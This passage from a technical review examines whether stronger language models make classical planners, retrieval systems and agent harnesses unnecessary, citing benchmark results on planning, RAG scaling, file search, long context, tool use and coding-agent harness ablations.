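| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

LAMA is a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu won a main track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is small and varies by problem type. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Stronger language models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what the best ones can now do.

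Disguising the names in planning problems now reduces the best models' performance much less. Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems after the names were disguised, so recall alone doesn't explain the result. Names still matter a lot to some systems. When Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the facts in blocks problems, one model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%.

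Language models have not absorbed classical planners, because they needed clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and they might have solved more with similar computing resources. The test also accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

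### What a planner guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Standard planners can guarantee both, given a correct description of the problem and enough time and memory, while a language model guarantees neither, even if its success rate is high.

Gemini solved 68% of the ordinary problems. If it had returned a plan for every problem, 115 of the 360 plans would have been invalid, and a user without a checker could not have told which. A user who accepts only the plans that pass the checker VAL gets 245 valid plans and no answer to the other 115 problems, so the combined system never returns an invalid plan, even though the model alone can. Checking also takes little compute, because VAL only follows the plan and tests each action's preconditions and the final goal, while finding a plan may require an enormous search.

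Having a language model review an agent's actions does not provide the same protection as a program that checks them against the rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents in a simulator where an impossible action ended the task. Impossible actions ended 67% of attempts on solvable tasks without a reviewer, and 66% when the same model reviewed each action first. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen and could not inspect the situation itself. A program with the rules would have caught every impossible action in advance, though the agent would still have had to find a better one.

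Complete planners are useful for unsolvable problems because they can try every reachable situation and establish that no plan exists, provided there are few enough situations to search. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 blocks problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full but invalid plan for 54. The older models in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised unsolvable tasks in only 8.9% of attempts.

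The guarantee covers only the problem as described. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models translate box-pushing puzzles into PDDL and hand them to a planner such as Fast Downward. People wrote and checked the general rules, but the model has to describe each puzzle. If the model puts a wall in the wrong place, the planner can return a valid plan for the wrong puzzle. That plan would also pass VAL if VAL used the same description.

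Language models are most useful when a task comes without a formal description. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a reasoning model plans for robots while an external checker examines its draft plans, sends back corrections and stops the reasoning once a plan is valid. The classical planner Fast Downward solves every problem in the same tests, but the researchers keep the language model because it can interpret tasks more flexibly, and use the checker to make its plans more reliable.

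## Do larger models still need retrieval?

Retrieval supplements a language model's knowledge, as a planner supplements its reasoning. Whether scale absorbs retrieval depends on which part of retrieval one means. Larger models retain more of their training data, which seems to make retrieval less necessary.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis and colleagues gave the standard design its name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe the usual steps:

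1. Before any question arrives, a program splits the documents into passages.
2. An embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). The program stores the vectors in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program fetches the passages with the closest vectors.
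4. The program puts these passages in the prompt along with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

A common way to measure closeness is to multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Suppose the question "Can I return these shoes?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a passage about refunds has (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about shoe sizes has (1, 0). The refund passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the shoe size passage scores 0.8, so the refund passage ranks first. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

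An older method, BM25, searches the documents for the words in the question and gives rare words more weight. It can miss a passage about refunds if a customer asks for "my money back", but it is often more reliable for names, product codes and code snippets. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

A larger model might not need this design's rules for choosing what to look up, the facts stored outside the model, or the index.

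### Choosing what to look up

The first RAG systems ran one search per question. Designers then added rules for further searches. FLARE, for example, searches again when the model has low confidence in its next sentence. Later work trained models to decide when to search. Self-RAG's model writes markers that trigger searches and grade the results, and Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to alternate between reasoning and searching.

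*Dr-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed search stage with letting the agent choose when to search. It used 100 of the 830 difficult questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 web documents. An agent that had to submit all its searches at the start answered 79 correctly, using 60 tool calls per question. An agent that could search at any point answered 82, using 26. The difference in correct answers could be chance, but the saving in tool calls is large. A capable model no longer seems to need a hand-written search schedule, though it still needs a search tool.

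### Facts the model has already read

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of retrieval changes with scale. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model five retrieved passages per question, from datastores (searchable text collections) of different sizes.

They summarised the results in a formula for the loss L, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability:

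L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, which falls as models and training sets grow. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted to each benchmark. If δ and ζ were both zero, retrieval would help every model equally.

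On seven of nine benchmarks both exponents were positive, so the gain shrank as models grew and as they trained on more text per parameter. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the exponent for model size, δ, was 0.60. Tripling model size with the same amount of text per parameter therefore multiplies the gain by 3^(−0.60), which cuts it roughly in half.

Singh and colleagues found that small datastores provided most of the benefit of retrieval. With one datastore token per model parameter, the models achieved a median of 91% of the largest observed gain, and datastores up to 20 times larger added little.

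Retrieval also helped when the model had already been trained on the text being searched. For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching their own training data gave 72% to 92% of the gain from searching unseen text. Retrieval therefore mostly gave these models access to information from their training data that they had not fully learned.

The formula describes the probability of the right answer, but accuracy followed a different pattern. Larger models with more training generally gained more accuracy from retrieval on the multiple-choice benchmarks. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 2%, and a relevant passage raises these to 4% and 6%. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model starts at 20% and 25%, and the passage changes these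 to 30% and 20%. The probability of the right answer rises by only half, but the model now chooses it.

Small models can even lose from retrieval. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters gained 8.0 points on questions it couldn't answer alone and lost 51.2 points on those it could. About 18.5% of the questions were in the second group, so the overall effect was

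0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

When every question came with a passage containing the answer, the overall effect was positive, but only 4.2 points.

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) tested larger training runs in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models, let them search their training data during use, and calculated how much more training would have improved the models as much as searching did. The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school, university and professional subjects.

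| Training operations | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

Here the gain in accuracy fell with scale, from about 12 points to under 6. This need not contradict Singh and colleagues, because the two studies cover different ranges of training compute. Their largest run used at most 1.8 × 10²¹ operations (by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each training token), about a third as many as the smallest run in the table. Perhaps the benefit of retrieval grows with scale at first, as models become able to use the passages, and then shrinks, as they already know more of the answers.

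The strongest current models are far beyond the range of both studies. They also search repeatedly, while the models in these experiments received one batch of passages. Even within the studied range, Singh and colleagues' formula was off by 11% on average for a model size left out of the fit. The MMLU trend suggests that retrieval of widely taught knowledge matters less to today's largest models, but it doesn't show how much less.

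Retrieval still helps with rare facts. Fang and colleagues used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 1.5% to 74.0%. A larger model would know more of those facts without retrieval, but storing rare facts in parameters is inefficient.

### Facts the model could not have learned

Making a model larger does not give it facts that were absent from its training data, such as the terms of a company's private contracts or news published after the data was collected. Other facts, such as the contents of a software project, keep changing.

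Training the model further on such material is possible in principle, but Tang and colleagues note that this requires access to the model's parameters, costs more as the data grows, and can damage existing abilities. If the material is a codebase, the next edit would also make the training out of date. With an index, a program only has to reprocess the changed passages, as Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*.

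A model of any size needs outside text for these facts, but an index is only one way to get that text into the prompt.

### Searching without an index

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the index and gave an agent the documents as ordinary files, a method they call direct corpus interaction. The agent searched the files with terminal commands, the most important of which was grep, which prints every line that contains a given piece of text. To find a company's 2024 report, the agent can search for the company's name, keep only the lines that also contain "2024", and read the text around a match.

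On BrowseComp-Plus, this agent answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for an agent that used an embedding retriever. It also cost 29% less in total ($1,016 versus $1,440). Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The improvement came mainly from what the agent could do after finding a document. The terminal agent solved 176 questions that the retrieval agent did not, while the reverse was true for 76. In 142 of the 176, the retrieval agent had found at least one relevant document, and in 59 it had found all of them. Terminal commands made it easier to combine clues and check exact wording.

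The terminal agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and the retrieval agent ran in the benchmark's own, simpler program, so this was not a clean removal test. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) showed how much differences in setup matter. An earlier agent using GPT-5 and BM25 had scored 58.3%. Hsu, Yang and Lin adjusted BM25's settings for long documents and let the agent browse up to 1,000 results instead of reading the top five. With the same model, the score rose to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% of an earlier agent with an embedding retriever, so some of the apparent weakness of indexes was due to poor configuration. With GPT-5.5, their system reached 83.1%.

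Terminal search also becomes less practical as the collection grows. A search with grep scans the files every time, whereas an index does most of that work once, in advance. Li and colleagues added irrelevant documents to the collection and tested the agent on 100 questions. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised tool calls per question from 39 to 87. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 questions.

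Lu and colleagues restored the index but used it only to narrow the search. Their agent uses a retriever to copy promising documents into a folder, then searches the folder with terminal commands. As the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents, the agent's correct answers fell only from 80 to 70 out of 100. Terminal search alone became too slow to test at the largest sizes.

The terminal commands still mattered. The agent's score fell from 82 to 40 when Lu and colleagues stopped it from searching across the documents in its folder but still let it see the retriever's ranking.

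*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) uses embeddings to decide which files grep should read first and which matches to show the model. With GPT-5.4 mini and 100,000 documents, its best version scored 84%, compared with 78% for plain terminal search, and used 24 tool calls per question instead of 99. It still scored 79% with a million documents. So the embedding index has persisted for large collections, where it now helps a capable agent decide where to look.

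### Text search against vector search

Once an agent can search repeatedly, the choice of harness often matters more than whether the search matches words or vectors. Lu and colleagues' system scored 80 out of 100 with BM25 and 82 with an embedding retriever.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared text search with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. Text search won in all ten when the harness put the results directly into the prompt. When the harness instead saved the results to a file for the model to open, vector search won in five of the ten. The text search score of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness fell especially far, from 93.1% to 55.2%.

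The harness also mattered when the delivery method stayed the same. With text search, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos, the researchers' own harness, and 76.7% in Claude Code. But Chronos starts with 15 passages from vector search, so embeddings probably contributed to its text-search score. The Claude Code result is also unstable. A second experiment with the same model, questions and full chat histories gave 94.0%, and this 17.3-point difference is as large as most of those the researchers set out to explain.

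Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues got the opposite result on questions about software projects. Across four models, an agent with a vector index answered an average of 65.2% of 720 questions correctly. An agent that explored the files with terminal-style commands averaged 46.2%, and each correct answer cost more than twice as much. This agent's planner delegated the search to a second agent, which returned only a summary. The largest share of failures, 41.8%, occurred in this hand-off. The study is therefore stronger evidence against this two-agent design than against text search.

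### Long context windows as a substitute

Another way to avoid retrieval is to put all the documents in the prompt. Several models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, have grown to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. That is enough for a shelf of books, but BrowseComp-Plus contains about 519 million words, so less than 0.2% of it would fit.

When the documents fit in the prompt, including them all often works better than retrieval. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which long prompts were generally more accurate but much more expensive. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), the long prompts averaged about 248,000 tokens and cost 11.8 cents per question. Retrieval reduced this to about 8,500 tokens and 0.5 cents, though the 0.5 cents excludes some of the cost of running the search.

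Caching narrows the cost difference when people ask many questions about the same documents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for tokens already processed and cached. The first question about a million tokens of documents would cost at least $8, and each later question about 20 cents while the cache lasts. Sending 8,500 new tokens of retrieved passages would cost about 7 cents per question.

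Models also use very long prompts less reliably. Many can almost always find a single sentence hidden in a long text, but *SCOUT* (2026) reports that accuracy drops when the evidence is implicit or scattered. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with a million.

Newer models' scores drop less as the input gets longer. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's results on GraphWalks, a test in which the model follows connections through a large network written out as text. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 with 256,000 tokens and 68.1 with a million, a drop of about 18 points. The newer and stronger Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4, a drop of about 12.

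Practical tasks with long documents remain difficult. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time. Some of that difficulty comes from the medicine itself, so better retrieval might not help much.

Long windows have therefore replaced retrieval for some small, stable collections, especially those queried often enough to benefit from caching. For larger collections, they mainly change how much a system retrieves. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) reports that a regulatory compliance system still had to select text, because longer prompts were slower, cost more and left less of the model's attention for the relevant passages. The system starts with short passages and reads a whole document when the extra evidence is likely to justify the longer prompt.

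## How much of the tools and harness around an agent does a strong model still need?

An agent that searches files with terminal commands needs a search program and some way to decide when to run it and what to search for. Early systems left much less to the model, but in current agents the model makes those decisions, and a harness passes text between the model and its tools.

### How the choice of tool moved into the model

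In *MRKL Systems* (2022), Karpas, Abend and colleagues connected a language model to "experts" such as a calculator, a currency converter and a company database. A router sent each question to the most suitable expert, or to the language model if no expert was suitable. People chose the experts and prepared training examples for them, but the router was already a neural network rather than hand-written rules.

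The router also had to translate the question into an expression the calculator could evaluate, such as "12 − 1" when someone has twelve balls and loses one. Karpas and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this on one-digit problems and tested it on numbers with up to nine digits. With the calculator, it got every addition right and at least 98% of the multiplications at each length. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 80.4% of three-digit additions right, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones.

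The remaining errors came from sending the calculator the wrong numbers or operation, and small changes in wording could make these errors common. When the training problems used digits and the test problems spelled the numbers out, accuracy fell to 15.6%.

A year later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, removed the separate router and taught the language model to call tools while writing. They had almost no human examples of good tool use, so they made their own training data:

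1. They showed the model a few examples of tool calls and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text.
2. A program ran the calls and recorded the results.
3. The program kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict.
4. They trained the model on the text with the remaining calls left in.

A call passed the third step if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction loss on the following words when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. Suppose a text reads "400 of the 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed", and the model has inserted a division just before "29%". If the loss is 2.5 without the call, 2.4 with the call alone and 0.9 with the result, the result lowers the loss by 1.5. With a threshold τ of 1.0, the call stays in.

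The finished model had 6.7 billion parameters and could use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. On three sets of factual statements with a missing word, it scored between 5.2 and 18.6 points higher than the best version without tools. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. The test is weak evidence of how well it chooses between tools, because the model used the question-answering system 98.1% of the time. Schick and colleagues also kept some hand-written rules, allowing one call per input and making the model start a call whenever the marker for one was among its ten most likely next tokens.

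Reinforcement learning made even the filtering step unnecessary. *ToRL* (2025) describes models that learned to use code while solving mathematics problems, without first imitating examples of tool use. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME problems, about as well as some 32-billion-parameter models also trained with reinforcement learning. Allowing more tool calls per problem improved the results but made training much slower.

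*ReTool* (2025) trained a model on worked solutions that used code, then applied reinforcement learning. During training the model wrote more code, ran it earlier in its solutions and began to correct its own faulty programs. The language model therefore now does the router's job of deciding when to call a tool, but people still build the tools and define the format of the calls.

### Why a calculator is still useful

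Long multiplication shows why learning when to use a calculator doesn't make the calculator redundant. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 400 products of single digits, plus the additions. Suppose a model gets each product right 99.9% of the time, makes no other errors and doesn't check its work. The chance that all 400 are right is

0.999^400 = 67%

Multiplying two 50-digit numbers takes 2,500 single-digit products, and the chance of getting them all right falls to 8%. If the model uses a calculator, it only has to copy the two numbers. At the same error rate per digit, it would copy both correctly 96% of the time if they have 20 digits each and 90% of the time if they have 50.

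A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, and a reasoning model can check its work. But to multiply 50-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without checking, a model could make only about one error in 250,000 steps. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have absorbed the calculator, because it would have to write thousands of tokens to do what a processor does almost instantly. Models have less need of a calculator for short sums, and GPT-3 already got all the two-digit additions right.

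The same reasoning applies to code interpreters, which run any program the model writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that running code gives exact answers, whereas a language model generates text probabilistically. A code interpreter can also save tokens. In *ReTool*, the model's answers were about 40% shorter after reinforcement learning than before.

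### What happens when a model gets a computer

Coding agents extend this idea by giving a model access to a whole computer. Many systems add more layers, such as search procedures and teams of specialised agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested which of these layers still help by changing one at a time while keeping the model, hardware and time limit fixed.

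The tasks came from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions in which people tried to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The main measure was the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human entries. Each run had one A100 graphics processor, and most used GLM 5.2, a strong open-weight model.

The researchers first compared a model that could only write text with one that could use a computer. In the text-only version, a program gave the model a description of the task and a summary of the data, and the model replied with a complete script. The program ran the script and returned any errors for the model to fix. In the other version, the model worked in a coding environment where it could look at the data, edit files and run commands itself. Each version had six hours.

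Access to the coding environment had the largest effect in the study. It greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the strongest models tested, and also helped the much weaker Gemma 4. In the text-only version, a program already ran the model's code, so the gain came from letting the model run code at any point and see the results.

### Search rules against a single long session

The next layer was search. Brilliantov and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours, split into sessions that each produced one solution, and compared four rules for choosing the starting point of the next session. One rule always continued from the latest solution and another from the best so far. A third started afresh every time. The fourth, called UCB1, balanced good solutions against neglected ones, much as AlphaZero's search does with chess moves. It continued from the solution with the highest value of

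rank / (N − 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(N + 1) / (children + 1))

where N is the number of solutions so far, rank runs from 0 for the worst to N − 1 for the best, and children is the number of later solutions that started from this one. Suppose there are five solutions. The best has four children and gets 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. The second best has none and gets 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, so the agent works on that one next.

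The choice of rule made no significant difference. The two rules furthest apart were UCB1 and starting afresh, and UCB1 beat 2.7 percentage points more of the human entries (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6).

The researchers then removed the search rules and let the agent work in one session for the full 24 hours. This version, which they call Malena, won medals in 59.4% of attempts on 29 competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than with each of the four rules. All four differences were statistically significant.

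Part of this advantage seems to come from being able to check how much time is left. Malena had tools for checking the remaining time and the load on the hardware, for running jobs in the background and for registering submissions. Without the job tools, its medal rate did not change significantly (62.1%). Without the time and hardware tool as well, the rate fell to 50.6%, about the level of the search rules. This suggests that a strong agent can run its own search at least as well as these rules can, and does better if it can see how much time is left.

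Scheduled messages about the time lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%, perhaps because they distracted the agent. It apparently did best when it could check the clock but received no such messages.

The run records suggest that the search rules added so little because the model was running the search itself. Malena usually built one general program and then spent the rest of the session testing changes to it, reusing its data-loading code and trained models. Early on it worked on every stage of the program, and near the end it concentrated on combining models and other ways to raise the score.

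### Do several agents do better than one?

Another common layer divides the work among several agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested three ways to do this on 14 competitions, excluding any that Gemma 4 could solve or that Kimi K3 could not. They encouraged the agent to delegate work to helpers, ran three separate agents at once, or ran three agents that could message each other. The agents had to share one machine. The table gives the medal rate for the submission the system chose and for the best submission it produced.

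| Setup | Chosen submission | Best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent with helpers | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of these setups did significantly better than a single agent. Helpers and separate agents had lower medal rates, but the differences could be due to chance. Agents that exchanged messages did significantly worse, by 22.4 points, with a confidence interval from 10.8 to 33.7.

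Much of that loss came from choosing the wrong submission. The agents that exchanged messages produced a medal-winning submission in 53.0% of runs, but the system chose one in only 33.3%. It chose based on scores the agents had calculated on data they set aside for testing. In related experiments, the researchers suspected that such scores are hard to compare when sessions set aside different data, and that may have happened here too.

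A shorter experiment suggests that exchanging messages is not always so harmful. In 12-hour runs with scheduled time reminders, one agent had a medal rate of 40.3% and three agents exchanging messages had 35.1%, but the difference was not significant. Three agents might also do better with a machine each, although that would triple the hardware budget and so wouldn't be a fair test of the design. Brilliantov and colleagues leave open whether there are better ways to coordinate strong agents.

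### Specialised harnesses and a weaker model

Simple versions of these layers might not show what a carefully built system can do, so Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published harnesses on 30 competitions, again with 24 hours per run. MLEvolve runs a tree search over complete scripts and uses the model in text-only calls. AiScientist keeps its state in files and logs and can start helper agents. Arbor's coordinator keeps a tree of ideas and sends them to other agents to test. ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers under a central plan. The table gives the medal rates.

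| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not tested | 20.0% | 22.2% | not tested |

With GLM 5.2, the single session was significantly better than every specialised harness. With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's lead was not significant.

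Gemma 4, the weakest of the four models, was the exception. With MLEvolve it beat 42.9% of human entries on average, compared with 32.4% in a single session. This difference was significant, although the difference in medals was not. MLEvolve controls when the model drafts, improves or debugs a script, which a weaker model may not manage well by itself over 24 hours. The researchers raise another possibility, that Gemma 4's smaller context window makes it lose important details in long sessions when the harness summarises earlier work to make room.

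The competitions are public, so the models may have seen solutions in training. The single session was also competitive on NatureBench, where agents try to beat results from recent scientific papers. With GLM 5.2, it beat the published result on 21.7% of tasks, compared with 17.5% for AiScientist and 10.8% for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, AiScientist was slightly ahead, at 27.1% compared with 26.7% for the single session.

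The comparisons gave every system the same time and hardware but not the same number of tokens. With GLM 5.2, model calls cost about $12 per run for Malena and $2 for AiScientist, because Malena's single session resends its whole history to the model at every turn. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours adds $24 to $85 to each run, so Malena is between 12% and 39% more expensive overall. This difference is small enough to call the extra layers absorbed for GLM 5.2 on this kind of task. Where model calls are the main expense, a harness that starts shorter sessions could still be worthwhile.

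### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Commercial coding agents have also acquired more elaborate harnesses, and their developers release new versions several times a week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these changes improve results when the model stays the same. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same Qwen model. Each release made two attempts to fix each of 50 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with ten minutes per attempt.

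On average, the agent fixed 30.5% of the bugs. Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest scored highest. The rank correlation between release order and success was 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

Some of this variation is noise. Two runs of the same release on the same bug had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. At that rate, 35 identical releases would probably show a gap of about ten points between the best and the worst. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observed a gap of 16 points. Individual releases may therefore have helped or hurt, but the test is too small to identify most of them.

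The increase in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest used nearly 668,000. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each task grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These increases compound because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor from the day before and fixed the same share of bugs. Every change in it had passed the project's automatic tests, which checked that the software ran but not how well the agent worked or how many tokens it used.

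The ten-minute limit may have been unfair to later releases, which take more turns. The study also used one fairly weak model and compared complete harnesses with each other, so it shows that developing this harness further didn't reliably help that model, not that the model could have managed without one. New features may have helped somewhat, since releases with more feature work tended to fix more bugs, although they also used more tokens.

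### Harnesses that make weaker models much better

Other researchers have found very large gains from harnesses. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The tasks were questions about what people in a story know, believe or want, such as where Ben will look for a ball that Anna moved while he was out of the room.

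Each builder model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a harness, tested it and revised it. The researchers then tried the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy was 0.488 without a harness and 0.763 with one, across 57 runs. Accuracy improved in every run, reaching 0.912 in the best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a harness. GPT-5.4-mini also improved without a stronger builder, reaching 0.681 with harnesses it wrote itself.

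Much of the gain came from answering questions in code, without the model. The story questions follow regular patterns, so a program can record who was in the room when the ball moved and work out the answer. In the runs where Qian and colleagues could trace each answer, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered alone (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, with a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered practically all the questions, leaving almost none for GPT-5.4-mini, and accuracy was 0.879. These harnesses are better described as expert programs that a language model wrote for a predictable task.

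The stronger model gained less from the harness. With the same five builders, Gemini-3.5-flash's score rose from 0.761 to 0.871, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.488 to 0.750. Almost all of Gemini's improvement came from the one test, out of four, that code could solve most easily. The harness made Gemini worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, but it never made GPT-5.4-mini worse.

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, covers a wider range of tasks, including web shopping and software bugs. Its system reads records of an agent's runs and repeatedly rewrites the prompts, tools, memory and control rules. It improved results for 14 of 15 model-benchmark combinations, by 14.5 percentage points on average. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. A gain of 11.2 points is still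 large, so stronger models can benefit too.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, help explain why weaker models gain more. They let a language model improve the harness of small agents that plan trips. The agents often got stuck in loops or used up their steps, and any attempt that ended without a plan scored zero. The average score is therefore

S = r × q

where r is the share of tasks with a delivered plan and q is the average quality of those plans. With a better harness, Qwen3.5-4B delivered plans for 88% of tasks instead of 59%, and their average quality rose from 0.266 to 0.332. Its score went from 0.156 to 0.292, and more than half of the increase came from delivering more plans.

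A model that almost always delivers a plan can't gain much by delivering more of them. Qwen3.5-9B already delivered 97% of its plans, so its smaller improvement, from 0.305 to 0.390, had to come from better plans. The harness had stopped many of the loops, but about a quarter of the attempts still failed because the plan was poor.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ first in how strong their models are. Weak models break the required format, repeat themselves and lose track of their work. A harness can correct these mistakes, which strong models make less often. Qian and colleagues found that harnesses raised scores more where the model had more room to improve, but this is partly because scores have a maximum. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 0.98 out of 1 on one test without a harness, so a harness could have added at most 0.02. The cases where harnesses lowered Gemini's scores are better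 evidence, because the maximum score doesn't explain them.

How much a harness helps also depends on the type of task. Someone who has seen 195 story questions can write code that answers thousands more like them. But Kaggle competitions need a different program for each dataset, so a harness designed in advance can offer only general advice. Brilliantov and colleagues gave their agent eight written guides to common machine learning strategies, such as when to abandon an approach, and found no significant benefit.

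Papers also use the word "harness" to mean different things. In *HarnessX*, it includes the tools and the information the model receives at each step, and the system edited these two parts most often. Brilliantov and colleagues gave the model a coding environment before testing most of the other layers. If they had counted it as part of the harness, they could have accurately reported that the harness had an enormous effect.

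Tian and colleagues removed parts of their harnesses one at a time and found a similar division. The gains came mainly from parts that gave the agent new information or abilities, such as a record of its progress, a file of lessons from earlier attempts and extra tools. Parts that enforced good behaviour, such as compulsory checkpoints and a gate before the final answer, mostly made no measurable difference. Parts that add information or abilities therefore seem more likely to last than parts that control how the model organises its work. But written lessons helped the small planning agents, while the strategy guides did not help GLM 5.2, so even added information can become unnecessary as models improve.

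Large differences between harnesses can also come from faults in one of them. MLEvolve won no medals in ten competitions when it ran DeepSeek V4 Flash at the maximum reasoning setting. At the medium setting, it won medals in 25.0% of runs because shorter calls let it try more than three times as many solutions. Brilliantov and colleagues used the medium setting in their comparison. Other gaps are unstable, like the one Sen and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6 in searches of chat histories. A gap between two harnesses shows that a bad setup can hold a model back, but it doesn't show that a strong model needs an elaborate one.

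### What the minimal harness still contains

Malena's harness is small, but the agent depends on several parts of it:

- Execution: the agent can run commands and see their output, including error messages.
- Files: it can read the data and save code, notes and trained models for later attempts.
- Permissions: it can run only commands on a short list, and it never sees the hidden test scores.
- A clock: it can check how much time is left.

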